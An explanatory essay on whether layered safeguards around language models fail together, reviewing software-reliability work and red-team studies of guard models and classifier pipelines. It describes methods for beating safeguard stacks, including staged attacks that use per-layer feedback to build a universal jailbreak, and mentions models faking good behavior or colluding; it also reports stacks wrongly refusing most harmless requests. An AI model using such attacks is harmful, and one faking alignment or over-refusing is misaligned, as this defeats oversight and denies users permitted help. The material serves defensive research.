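Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have let them reject independence with 99 percent confidence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

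In one pair, a program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, they would most likely have had none in common. Using the Irvine program as a backup would have prevented none of the Virginia program's failures. Yet the correlation between their failures is only about 0.59, because even when one program fails on every input the other fails on, ρ can reach 1 only if both fail equally often.

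Some of the shared failures happened because students made the same mistakes. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

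In other cases, Knight and Leveson found programs failing on the same input because of different mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of the code. This puzzled them, but they eventually traced the connection to what the programs were computing for that input. Similarly, two safeguards can miss the same request because of different flaws.

Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their complaints at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics held that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cited their own study of six programs, in which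 the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures coincide, and that they could find no test of independence in the UCLA study's published results. A team led by NASA ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities, written by a method closely related to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that team. Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. Their critics may be right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared failures, but they offered no measurements to show it.

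Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for one small program, and they didn't say that extra versions are useless. In their data, a single version failed on 0.0007 of the inputs on average, and a vote among three failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.000001 of the inputs, about 40 times less often than it did.

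Shape of Code reports that in June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors in place of students. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Two or more Pascal programs failed together on 426 inputs, compared with 6 expected if failures were independent. The figures for Rust were 424 and 6, and for Python 424 and 57. Using several vendors and languages didn't make the failures independent. The experiment tested code rather than safeguards, but it gives developers some reason to doubt that classifiers from different companies will fail independently.

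### What the layers of a language-model stack have in common

For language models, the best-supported source of shared failure is the one Eckhardt and Lee described, that some requests are hard for every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each layer of a seven-layer stack separately with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which ones got through. Difficulty, measured by how readily the unprotected model answered a request, explained 71 percent of the association between layers, excluding pairs that included a separate guard model. On a model with stronger safety training, the share explained fell by about half.

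Ambiguity is one likely reason for difficulty. A customer who asks the bakery's assistant how much acid a sponge can take may be a curious baker or someone piecing together the forbidden lemon cake. If both would use the same words, no layer can distinguish them by the words alone, and the developer must either refuse the baker or help the other customer. But Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how easily the model gave an answer, not how ambiguous the request was, so how much of the overlap comes from ambiguity remains conjecture.

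Layers may also share a base model. Developers often make a classifier by further training a general language model, which may come from the same family as the model it guards. Darapaneni and colleagues warn about this but don't measure it. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest a related mechanism. Several layers, such as activation classifiers, depend on the guarded model itself, and earlier research had found that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a model's answer. An input that disturbs the model at that point might therefore mislead several layers at once. They present this as a hypothesis, which their experiment couldn't separate from other explanations.

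Older work on machine learning has established that models trained on overlapping data tend to make the same errors. A developer who uses one collection of harmful examples to train both the refusals and the classifiers could therefore leave the same gaps in each. The Alotaibi and Ahmed stack can't show how much this matters, because only two of its trained layers, both activation classifiers, shared training data. A shared written policy could have a similar effect if it omits some kind of harm, though this too is conjecture.

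Finally, layers often read the same text. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this alone produces correlated failures whenever some texts are harder than others, and Knight and Leveson observed the same effect in programs. An input classifier and the guarded model both have to judge the customer's question, while an output classifier can also read the answer. This is a good reason to expect layers placed at different points to share fewer failures, but it is an inference from the design, and a developer would have to measure the overlap in a particular stack.

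### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai examined the same problem for alignment techniques, the methods developers use or propose to keep an AI system from causing harm. They judged seven techniques against seven conditions under which one might fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. A developer can reward a model for answers that human raters prefer (human feedback), use another AI as the rater (AI feedback), or have a weaker supervisor train a stronger model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and alters them directly. The two more radical techniques are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own, and iterated amplification,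 in which a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined result.

| Condition for failure | Techniques prone to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
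| Models learn early to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training on bad examples spoils behavior broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
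| Good behavior in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

The three techniques that are easy to adopt share five of the seven failure conditions. For instance, each relies on a supervisor who can recognize good work, so all three are at risk of failing when good work is hard to recognize. Adding AI feedback to human feedback may therefore bring less protection than one would expect from two techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because they share only the danger of bad generalization. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, and argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a stronger one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

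The individual judgments are debatable. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their explanations don't always match their table. They write that extreme abilities would be a problem for Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. They also write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as not prone to them.

The comparison is a theoretical analysis of training and design methods, not a test of deployed filters. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, which they consider promising because it works so differently. They were also mainly concerned with AI systems that cause harm by their own actions, rather than with jailbreaks by users. The table shows that techniques can fail under the same condition but not how often they would, so nobody can derive a value of ρ from it. It does support the narrower claim that several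 rounds of refusal training, which usually relies on feedback of this kind, shouldn't count as several independent layers.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Every rate so far has been an average over some mix of requests, and an attacker deliberately changes that mix. Even without an attacker, an average may not hold for a different mix. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn that a program's reliability can differ considerably from one user to another, and that engineers can't test it on one mix of inputs and predict how reliable it will be on another.

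Littlewood and Strigini write the joint failure rate of two intrusion detectors as a sum over all possible attacks. Each term is an attack's frequency multiplied by both detectors' chances of missing it. The detectors determine only the chances of a miss, because the frequencies are "under the control of attackers". Independence measured on ordinary traffic therefore applies only to the attack frequencies in that traffic, and an attacker has no reason to keep to them.

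Suppose two layers each miss one harmful request in 100, independently except for one rare kind of request that both always miss. This kind makes up one in 100,000 of the harmful requests that the developer normally sees. In a test of 100,000 such requests, both layers would miss about 11, compared with 10 if their misses were fully independent. The correlation is about 0.001, and the developer could easily attribute the extra miss to chance. An attacker who discovers the rare kind will send only requests of that kind, and all of them will get past both layers.

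The same was true of the missile programs. The pair from Virginia and Irvine failed together on only 323 of a million random inputs, but an enemy who could choose the radar echoes would have needed just one of those inputs to make both fail.

An attacker can also exploit hard requests even when the layers' failures on those requests are uncorrelated. In the bakery example, each layer misses 55 percent of oblique questions, and the two layers fail independently on them. An attacker who asks only oblique questions therefore gets past both layers 30 percent of the time, compared with 3.25 percent for the ordinary mix. A developer who measured ρ on this attacker's traffic would get zero despite the high failure rate.

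Some security engineers object to using probabilities for deliberate attacks because attackers know what they are doing. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the system's owner is still uncertain about what an attacker will try and when it will succeed. They do accept one important difference from accidents, which is that intruders who find a hole may use it intensively until someone closes it. They therefore suggest measuring the time until the first successful intrusion, which is close to the effort needed for a first success, the measure that matters for a universal jailbreak.

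They also ask testers to report a detector's results separately for each type of attack instead of as one average. A pair of detectors can't miss a type of attack more often than the better of the two does, whatever the correlation. In the earlier example of two classifiers with opposite weaknesses, one misses 1 percent of plain questions and the other misses 1 percent of oblique ones. An attacker who chooses between the two kinds gets past both layers at most 1 percent of the time, even if the failures overlap completely. Tailored diversity therefore keeps much of its value against an attacker who picks the type of attack. The guarantee is weaker against one who searches within a type, because the oblique questions that the better classifier misses may share a feature that the attacker can learn to reproduce.

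A developer also can't predict an attacker's success by attacking each layer separately and comparing the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an attacker who faces one layer at a time will word the request differently for each. Two layers may each let through a question about lemon cake that the other would have stopped. The overlap in results shows which subjects are vulnerable, but not whether any single question gets past both layers. Testers have to attack the assembled stack to find that out.

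## Tests of whole stacks against attackers who adapt

Image recognition researchers were attacking combined defenses years before developers put classifiers around chatbots. They worried about adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough that a neural network misclassifies them. Several teams had proposed defenses by 2017, and other researchers had already broken many of them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defenses could be combined into a strong one.

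One combination they tested resembles the tailored diversity that Littlewood and Strigini recommend. It shows the network the original picture and two simplified copies, and raises an alarm if the network's outputs differ too much. Reducing the number of colors removes small changes spread over many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels. The designers had reported that their detector was right 99.74 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know it was there.

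Warren He and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and the defense, then measured how much the attacker had to alter each picture to succeed. On handwritten digits, the average alteration was 1.38 with no defense and 3.86 when the defense reduced the digits to two colors. With smoothing at its recommended setting it was 1.29, so smoothing alone did not make the attack harder. The full detector, which combined color reduction and smoothing, was not much stronger than color reduction alone. Similarly, beating a combination of three detectors not designed to work together took only slightly more alteration than beating the strongest of them. Altered pictures that beat one defense often beat others too, which may be one reason combining defenses helped so little.

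Developers of language models were slow to test defenses against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that most published defenses had been tested only against fixed lists of old attacks, or against generic automated attacks that used little computing power. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defenses using automated searches and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. The attack success rate was above 90 percent for most of the defenses, although the majority had originally been reported to have rates near zero. Two defenses that use extra prompt text to keep the model on the user's task let through as little as 1 percent of a fixed list of attacks, but more than 95 percent once the attacker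 adapted.

These results are a strong reason to distrust a low score on a fixed list. They are weaker evidence about layering, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defense alone. The researchers also gave the attacker large computing resources, since they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day shouldn't be called secure in the way a good cipher is. That is a reasonable standard for a single defense, but a study of compounding has to measure how much effort an attack takes.

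Defenses don't always fail almost completely against attackers who adapt. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted the same attack method to test defenses against malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Defenses that had done well against fixed attacks let through 29.5 to 82.0 percent of the adapted attacks, while the team's own defense let through 6.6 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5. The low figure is encouraging but provisional, because the same team built the defense and ran the attack.

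### Seven layers on two small models

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed published the most detailed test so far of how layers work together. They attacked seven layers one at a time, then four pairs and two larger stacks, each as a whole. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They repeated the work on Llama 2 7B, an open model from the same year that refuses far more readily.

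The attacker was a search program that had information about which defense was in place. It tried a median of 720 candidate inputs per harmful request. The researchers ran the whole search three times on 100 requests, making 300 attempts against each defense. The program started its attack on each layer with the inputs it had found against the unprotected model, just as a real attacker would keep anything that worked. The table gives the results on Vicuna with only one layer in place.

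| Layer | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers unprotected | 74% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier reads the request and the answer | 3% |
| Voting | The model answers several slightly altered copies of the request, and the majority decides whether to refuse | 65% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% |
| Middle activation classifier | Reads the model's internal numbers halfway through | 73% |
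| Odd-text check | Blocks text with unusual surface features, without using a model | 74% |
| Early activation classifier | Reads the internal numbers near the start | 75% |
| Cautionary system prompt | Encourages the model to refuse | 75% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the attack success rate. Voting reduced it slightly, and the other five layers left it within the margin of error of the unprotected rate. The two rates of 75 percent reflect the attacker's longer total search time against a protected model, not any help from those layers.

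The likelihood filter's effectiveness depended heavily on the type of attack. With the same threshold in both tests, the filter blocked all 100 inputs made by a standard method that ignored it, but none of the 100 that the search program had tailored to the filter.

### Shared requests and shared inputs

Researchers can mean three things when they ask whether two layers fail together. They may be asking whether an attacker who works on each layer separately can get the same forbidden requests past both, whether a single input can pass both, or whether an attacker can beat the two layers once they are combined in a stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three and warn against using any of them to predict the others.

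They first checked whether the attacker won the same requests against different layers. For every pair of layers, they calculated the correlation between the attacker's results on the 100 requests. As a baseline, they did the same for separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Those runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620, which they call the null. Because no layer was present, this correlation can only come from the attack, the requests and the grading.

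Correlations among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, but only five pairs exceeded the null, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons behind the null ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so an excess that small could easily be chance. The correlations alone therefore don't show that the layers share serious blind spots.

The correlation between the layers' failures averaged 0.585 across the 15 pairs, so the experiment didn't show that the layers fail independently. Most of that correlation comes from the difficulty of the requests, and allowing for difficulty lowered the average by 71 percent, to 0.171. The experiment found no pair of layers that clearly shares a weakness specific to that pair.

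A baseline from only two runs would have been misleading. On Vicuna, no pair exceeded the null until the third run lowered it. On Llama 2, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.504 with each other, but their correlations with the third were only 0.237 and 0.171. The attack rarely succeeded on that model, so a few requests could change the result.

To compare the layers on shared inputs, the researchers collected the 800 final inputs from all the searches, 100 from each, and ran each one past every layer. The likelihood filter and the early activation classifier had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 inputs. This does not prove that they share a deep flaw, since each gave the same results as having no layer at all. The odd-text check blocked 7 inputs, the middle activation classifier 30, and the guard model 786.

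A layer may block many inputs but add little protection. On Llama 2, the middle activation classifier blocked 514 of the 800 inputs, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, and its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The odd-text check blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the same inputs in any such comparison, since a tester can't otherwise tell whether the blocked inputs would have succeeded.

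### What happened when the layers were assembled

The researchers then attacked whole stacks on Vicuna. They compared each result with a prediction, the share of requests on which the attacker had beaten every layer of that stack in separate tests.

| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Best layer alone | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and odd-text check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
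| Both activation classifiers | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle activation classifier and cautionary prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Odd-text check and voting | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| All six layers without the guard model | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack outperformed its best layer, voting, by about seven percentage points, but it still let through ten points more than the separate tests had predicted.

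Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers. Their own baseline suggests a simpler explanation, at least for the pairs. Each run against the unprotected model succeeded on about 74 percent of requests, and two runs had a correlation of 0.620. By the formula for joint failures, two such runs would both succeed on only

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67,

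or 67 percent of requests. This is the same as the prediction for two of the pairs, although no layer is involved. A request can drop out of the prediction because the attacker was unlucky in one of the separate runs, while an attack on the assembled stack is a single run and can be unlucky only once. With six separate runs, luck would lower the prediction further. The practical warning still holds, since a developer who combines separate tests in this way will expect too much from the stack. But the gap doesn't establish that the layers weakened one another.

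Multiplying the attacker's success rates from the separate tests would be even more misleading. For the six layers without the guard model, the product is about 14 percent, compared with the measured 57.3 percent. The attacker fails on 26 percent of requests even with no layer, and the product counts this resistance from the model itself six times. Counting it only once gives about 64 percent. Most of these layers stopped almost nothing, so the experiment is a poor test of whether strong layers compound.

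Attacks succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts (2.3 percent) against all seven layers together and in 9 of 300 (3.0 percent) against the guard model alone. That difference is far too small to show whether the other six layers contributed anything.

The results on Llama 2 were similar where the attack succeeded often enough to compare them. The attack succeeded on 14.7 percent of requests to the unprotected model, 5.3 percent with only the cautionary prompt, and 6.3 percent against the six-layer stack. Adding the other five layers to the prompt therefore brought no measurable improvement. With the guard model included, all 300 attempts failed. But the guard model alone had let through only 1.3 percent, so we can't tell from this how much the other layers added.

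### The guard model against a different attacker

The guard model's success depended heavily on the type of attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the single-layer tests with an attacking language model that read the target's replies and revised its attempts. It used a median of 24 candidate inputs per request, compared with 720 for the search program.

With only one-thirtieth as many tries as the search program, the AI attacker did worse against the unprotected model, succeeding on 22 percent of requests instead of 74. It also did worse against six of the seven layers. Against the guard model, however, it succeeded on 19 percent of requests, compared with 3 percent for the search program. The researchers found that the guard model classified the search program's inputs as attacks but classified many of the AI attacker's as harmless.

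The AI attacker failed in 81 percent of its attempts when the guard model was in place and in 78 percent when the model was unprotected. Judged by these rates, the guard model gave little protection from this attacker, though the researchers cite the 81 percent figure as evidence that it isn't useless. The comparison may understate the guard model's value, since an attacker who starts with inputs that already beat the unprotected model has had extra search time.

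An attacker who tried both methods would have succeeded in 64 of the 300 attempts on the guard model, or 21 percent. Of these, 3 succeeded with both methods, 6 with only the search program and 55 with only the AI attacker. A developer who had tested only with the search program would have expected a success rate of about 3 percent.

The study reports no attack by the language model on the full seven-layer stack. Because the guard model provided nearly all of the stack's protection against the search program, the stack's 2.3 percent figure may be just as specific to that program. The other six layers might have stopped some of the inputs that the guard model missed, but the attacking language model succeeded on about as many requests against most of those layers as against the unprotected model.

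The finding about shared requests did hold for the second attacker. Two of its runs against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.296. Among the pairs of layers that didn't include the guard model, only one had a higher correlation, by 0.030.

These results come from two models, each with about seven billion parameters and roughly three years old at the time of the study. The researchers used one benchmark and gave the attacker only one message per attempt, so the results may not hold for current commercial models or long conversations. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. One of the researchers checked 618 of the hardest cases by hand and counted more successful attacks than the grader had, but these corrections didn't change the conclusion about pairs of layers.

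The method also works best on weak layers. If a layer stops nearly everything, it leaves too few failures to calculate a meaningful correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed say they have no solution to this problem, which affects the layers a developer would most want to combine.

### Beating a pipeline one layer at a time

In a paper published in March 2026, McKenzie and colleagues tested a stack with stronger layers against an attack designed for it. Their pipeline protects Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. One classifier reads the request and another reads only the answer. Both use Gemma 2, a general language model from Google, prompted with instructions and a few examples. They did better than ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that Google had trained from the same base model.

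The researchers set the classifiers strictly enough that the pipeline refused 15 percent of harmless requests. They call this rate impractically high for most uses and therefore favorable to the defender. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a set that excludes anything with a plausible innocent purpose. An attack counted as successful only if the answer received the highest harmfulness score.

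The attacks differed in what the attacker could see:

| Attacker | Access to the pipeline | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard attack | Sees only the final result and doesn't adapt | 0% |
| Attack on the layers in turn | Can tell which layer blocked each attempt | 71% |
| Attack prepared on a substitute | Full access to a similar pipeline of the attacker's own | 33% |

The standard attack and the attack on the layers in turn both had 40 tries at each request. Before the second attack, however, the attacker used stage feedback to find a way past one classifier and then the other. This preparation took 507 H100 GPU-hours, or about three weeks on a single GPU. The attacker had to do it only once, and the result worked on most of the requests in the set, so it amounts to a universal jailbreak for this pipeline.

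McKenzie and colleagues prepared the attack one classifier at a time, as with the clicking lock. They ran 20 searches of 1,024 rounds each against the input classifier and kept three of the results. Starting from each of those, they ran 20 searches of 512 rounds against the output classifier. The work on the two classifiers added up to 20,480 + 30,720 = 51,200 rounds. During the second stage, they counted an attempt as a failure if it no longer passed the input classifier, which is the risk of losing earlier progress that *r* represents.

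The attack did lose some progress, because the solutions for the classifiers sometimes interfered with the attack on the model itself and made the model's answers less helpful or off topic. Even with no classifiers in place, the staged attack drew fewer harmful answers from Qwen3 than the standard attack did. The 71 percent figure comes from the best of four finished attacks. The researchers worked on each layer greedily, without trying to protect their earlier gains, and suggest that a more careful attack could reduce the interference.

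The substitute pipeline's classifiers were built on Qwen3 with simpler instructions, so both the model and the prompt differed from the real ones. Preparation took only 15 processor hours, and the researchers then made just 40 tries per request on the real pipeline. This supports the idea that an inexact private copy can be useful, although the experiment gave the attacker some help. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising attacks by trying them on the real pipeline's individual classifiers. They argue that an attacker could make the same choice by testing combinations on the whole pipeline, but they didn't measure how much effort that would take.

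The difference between 71 and 33 percent doesn't isolate the effect of stage feedback, because the two attackers also had different information about the classifiers they trained on and searched for different lengths of time. The prepared attack also relied on the output classifier checking the answer only after it was complete, and would fail if the classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it.

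McKenzie and colleagues conclude that defense in depth works but that existing open safeguard models are easy to break. Their evidence supports both conclusions if "works" means that extra layers help. The classifiers stopped every standard attack, and even the best staged attack succeeded less often than the standard attack had on the unprotected model. But stopping every standard attack is no evidence that the layers' protection compounds. The researchers also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, two commercial models that have since been replaced, by attacking their components.

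### Searching for an input that passes two classifiers

In joint optimization, an attacker with access to every layer searches for one input that passes them all, instead of attacking the layers in turn. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on two closely related classifiers, saved at different points in one model's training. The attacker could inspect both in full and had 50 rounds of search for each prompt.

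After the attack, 11 of 20 prompts passed both classifiers, but some of these had already passed at least one before it began. Joint optimization succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had originally flagged. An attack aimed at only one classifier got past both on 1 of 6 such prompts.

The gap is in the expected direction, but the numbers are tiny. If the two kinds of attack were equally effective, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Leong didn't test the difference and notes that the two attacks came from separate runs with different prompts. The search also combined information from the two classifiers imperfectly, so a better method might succeed more often. However, extending the search to 200 rounds for the first ten prompts didn't produce a success on any of the three where it had failed.

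Unrelated classifiers were harder for the attacker to beat. Leong took 50 inputs that had beaten one classifier and tried them on Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier of a different design. None got past it, though with only 50 inputs the true success rate could be as high as about 7 percent. A solution to one classifier may therefore not work against an unrelated one, at least with attacks of this kind. But Leong didn't try optimizing an attack against two unrelated classifiers at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra work that would take.

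### Why success rates don't give a cost ratio

To find out whether a layer compounds, a researcher needs the ratio of the cost of the first successful attack with the layer to the cost without it. None of these studies reports that ratio. He et al. measured how much the attacker had to alter a picture, which is a different kind of cost, and Nasr et al. deliberately left cost out. Alotaibi and Ahmed and Leong gave the attacker a fixed budget and counted successes.

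A success rate at a fixed budget can be turned into a cost ratio only with a strong assumption. Suppose every try has the same chance of success on every request. The guard model's two results on Vicuna would then imply these ratios:

- For the search program, ln(1 − 0.74) / ln(1 − 0.03) ≈ 44.
- For the AI attacker, ln(1 − 0.22) / ln(1 − 0.19) ≈ 1.2.

The same layer would multiply one attacker's cost by about 44 and barely affect the other's. Neither number is reliable, because the assumption is false. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that the choice of request accounts for 69 percent of the variation in whether the search program succeeds. When an attack fails within a fixed budget, the result doesn't show whether the request needs twice as many tries, needs a million times as many, or is impossible.

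McKenzie and colleagues came closest, because they reported the computing time for their attacks. But they chose the length of each search in advance and didn't report when it first succeeded. They also gave no comparable figure for beating the model with only one classifier in place, so nobody can tell whether the second classifier doubled the attacker's work or multiplied it by a hundred. To measure that, they would have had to run the same search on the pipeline with one classifier and then with both, continue each run until its first success, and count the runs that never succeeded.

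## How verdicts are combined and what each layer costs honest users

A customer asks the bakery's assistant how long to bake a sponge cake. The input classifier flags the question, but the output classifier passes the answer. The developer's rule for combining the two verdicts determines whether the customer sees the answer and how many layers an attacker has to beat.

### Veto, escalation and agreement

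Under a veto, any single layer can block the exchange, so attackers and honest customers both have to get past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven-layer stack this way.

Under agreement, the system blocks an exchange only when several signals all fire. One mistaken signal won't get an honest customer blocked, but an attacker has to avoid triggering only one of them to get through.

Under escalation, a first check that uses little compute examines every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger check, which decides whether to block them. The stronger check doesn't examine what the first one lets through, so it can't catch an attack the first one misses. Escalation is a kind of agreement, since the system blocks an exchange only if both checks flag it. But the developer can set the first check to flag exchanges readily, because its false alarms lead to a second check instead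 of a refusal.

Suppose two classifiers err independently, each missing 10 percent of harmful requests and flagging 2 percent of harmless ones. For escalation, the developer replaces the first with a cheaper, more sensitive classifier that misses 1 percent of harmful requests and flags 10 percent of harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1% | 4% |
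| Agreement | 19% | 0.04% |
| Escalation | 10.9% | 0.2% |

The escalating pair misses slightly more attacks than the stronger classifier would alone, but it refuses a tenth as many honest customers and runs the stronger classifier on only a tenth of the harmless traffic.

These figures describe a fixed mix of requests. The choice of rule matters more against an adaptive attacker. Under a veto, the attacker normally has to get past the hardest layer. Under agreement, the attacker can pick whichever signal is easiest to suppress, so adding a signal can make the stack easier to get past. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports this weakness in a detector that flags a request only when two signals inside the model are both strong. An attacker who knew the design could suppress one of them and succeed in up to 53 percent of attempts.

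### One budget for false refusals

Honest users give up on a product that wrongly refuses them too often, so a developer has to limit false refusals. If any layer can veto a request, false refusals from every layer count toward that limit, so adding a layer usually means making the others more lenient.

Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, and those of harmful requests follow the same distribution shifted up by three standard deviations. The developer will accept false refusals on 1 percent of harmless requests.

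With one classifier, the developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score, so 1 percent of harmless requests are flagged. This threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the average harmful score, so the classifier misses 25 percent of harmful requests.

With two equally good classifiers, each gets half the budget, or 0.5 percent. Their thresholds rise to 2.58 standard deviations, and each now misses about 34 percent of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.336 × 0.336, or about 11 percent. If the misses have correlation ρ, the formula for joint failures gives

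0.113 + 0.223 × ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 28% |
| 1 | 34% |

Above a correlation of about 0.6, the pair misses more than the single classifier. The second layer still catches some requests that the first misses, but not enough to make up for the stricter threshold.

The example assumes normal curves of equal width, two equally good classifiers, an even split of the allowed false refusals, and requests that don't change in response to the defense. It also assumes that the two classifiers hardly ever refuse the same harmless request. This last assumption is unfavorable to the pair, because layers that miss the same harmful requests may well refuse the same harmless ones. If the false refusals were as correlated as the misses, each classifier could refuse somewhat more than 0.5 percent of harmless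 requests without raising the combined total. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair would then miss 19 percent of harmful requests instead of 22 percent, and at every correlation below one it would miss slightly fewer than the single classifier. A developer can measure the overlap in false refusals fairly easily, since harmless traffic is plentiful.

Improving one classifier can help as much as adding another. If better training moved the two curves from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations apart, the single classifier would miss 12 percent of harmful requests, almost the same as two fully independent classifiers of the original quality.

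The developer could also add the two scores and apply one threshold to the total. With independent scores and the same 1 percent budget, this misses about 3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 11 percent under a veto. Under a veto, a request that scores fairly high on both classifiers can still pass if neither score reaches its own threshold. Adding the scores can catch that request, because two moderately high scores can together exceed the threshold for the total. The advantage shrinks if the scores tend to rise and fall together.

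Agreement, which blocks a request only if both classifiers flag it, also does well in this example. Each classifier can flag 10 percent of harmless requests while the pair blocks only 1 percent, and the pair misses about 8 percent of harmful requests. A developer who tested only on a fixed list of requests might therefore prefer agreement to a veto, and would discover the weakness of agreement only when an attacker adapted.

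### False refusals in the seven-layer stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals in deep veto stacks, counting every harmless request that got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined. They used 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to their harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a collection designed to reveal excessive refusals. These are the results on Vicuna.

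| Layer or stack | Counterpart requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no layers | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Odd-text check | 8% | 16% |
| Early activation classifier | 15% | 17% |
| Voting | 20% | 31% |
| Middle activation classifier | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Cautionary system prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Refused by at least one layer tested alone | 60% | 90% |
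| All seven layers assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

A developer who tested the layers separately and pooled the refusals would expect the stack to refuse 60 percent of the counterpart requests. The stack actually refused 83 percent, including 23 requests that no layer had refused alone. On OR-Bench, it answered two of 400 requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the cautionary prompt and voting, which both change the model's input. Together these two layers can cause refusals that neither causes alone, and the activation classifiers then work from activations that the other layers have already changed. The extra refusals are better evidence that the layers interact than the gap they found in attack success. Luck in separate searches for attacks might explain much of that gap, but the refusal results didn't depend on a search for harmless requests that would get through.

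The layers tend to refuse the same harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that if the layers refused independently, they would together have refused 81 percent of harmless requests, well above the pooled 60 percent. That comparison exaggerates the overlap because it counts the model's own 8 percent refusal rate seven times. Counting it once gives about 68 percent, assuming every layer also refuses whatever the bare model refuses. The assembled stack refused more than either estimate, so interactions between the layers added more refusals than the overlap removed.

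Adding the other six layers to the guard model led to many more refusals for honest users without a detectable gain in security. The guard model alone refused 26 percent of the counterpart requests, while all seven layers together refused 83 percent. Removing the guard model would hardly have helped honest users, since the other six layers refused 82 percent without it.

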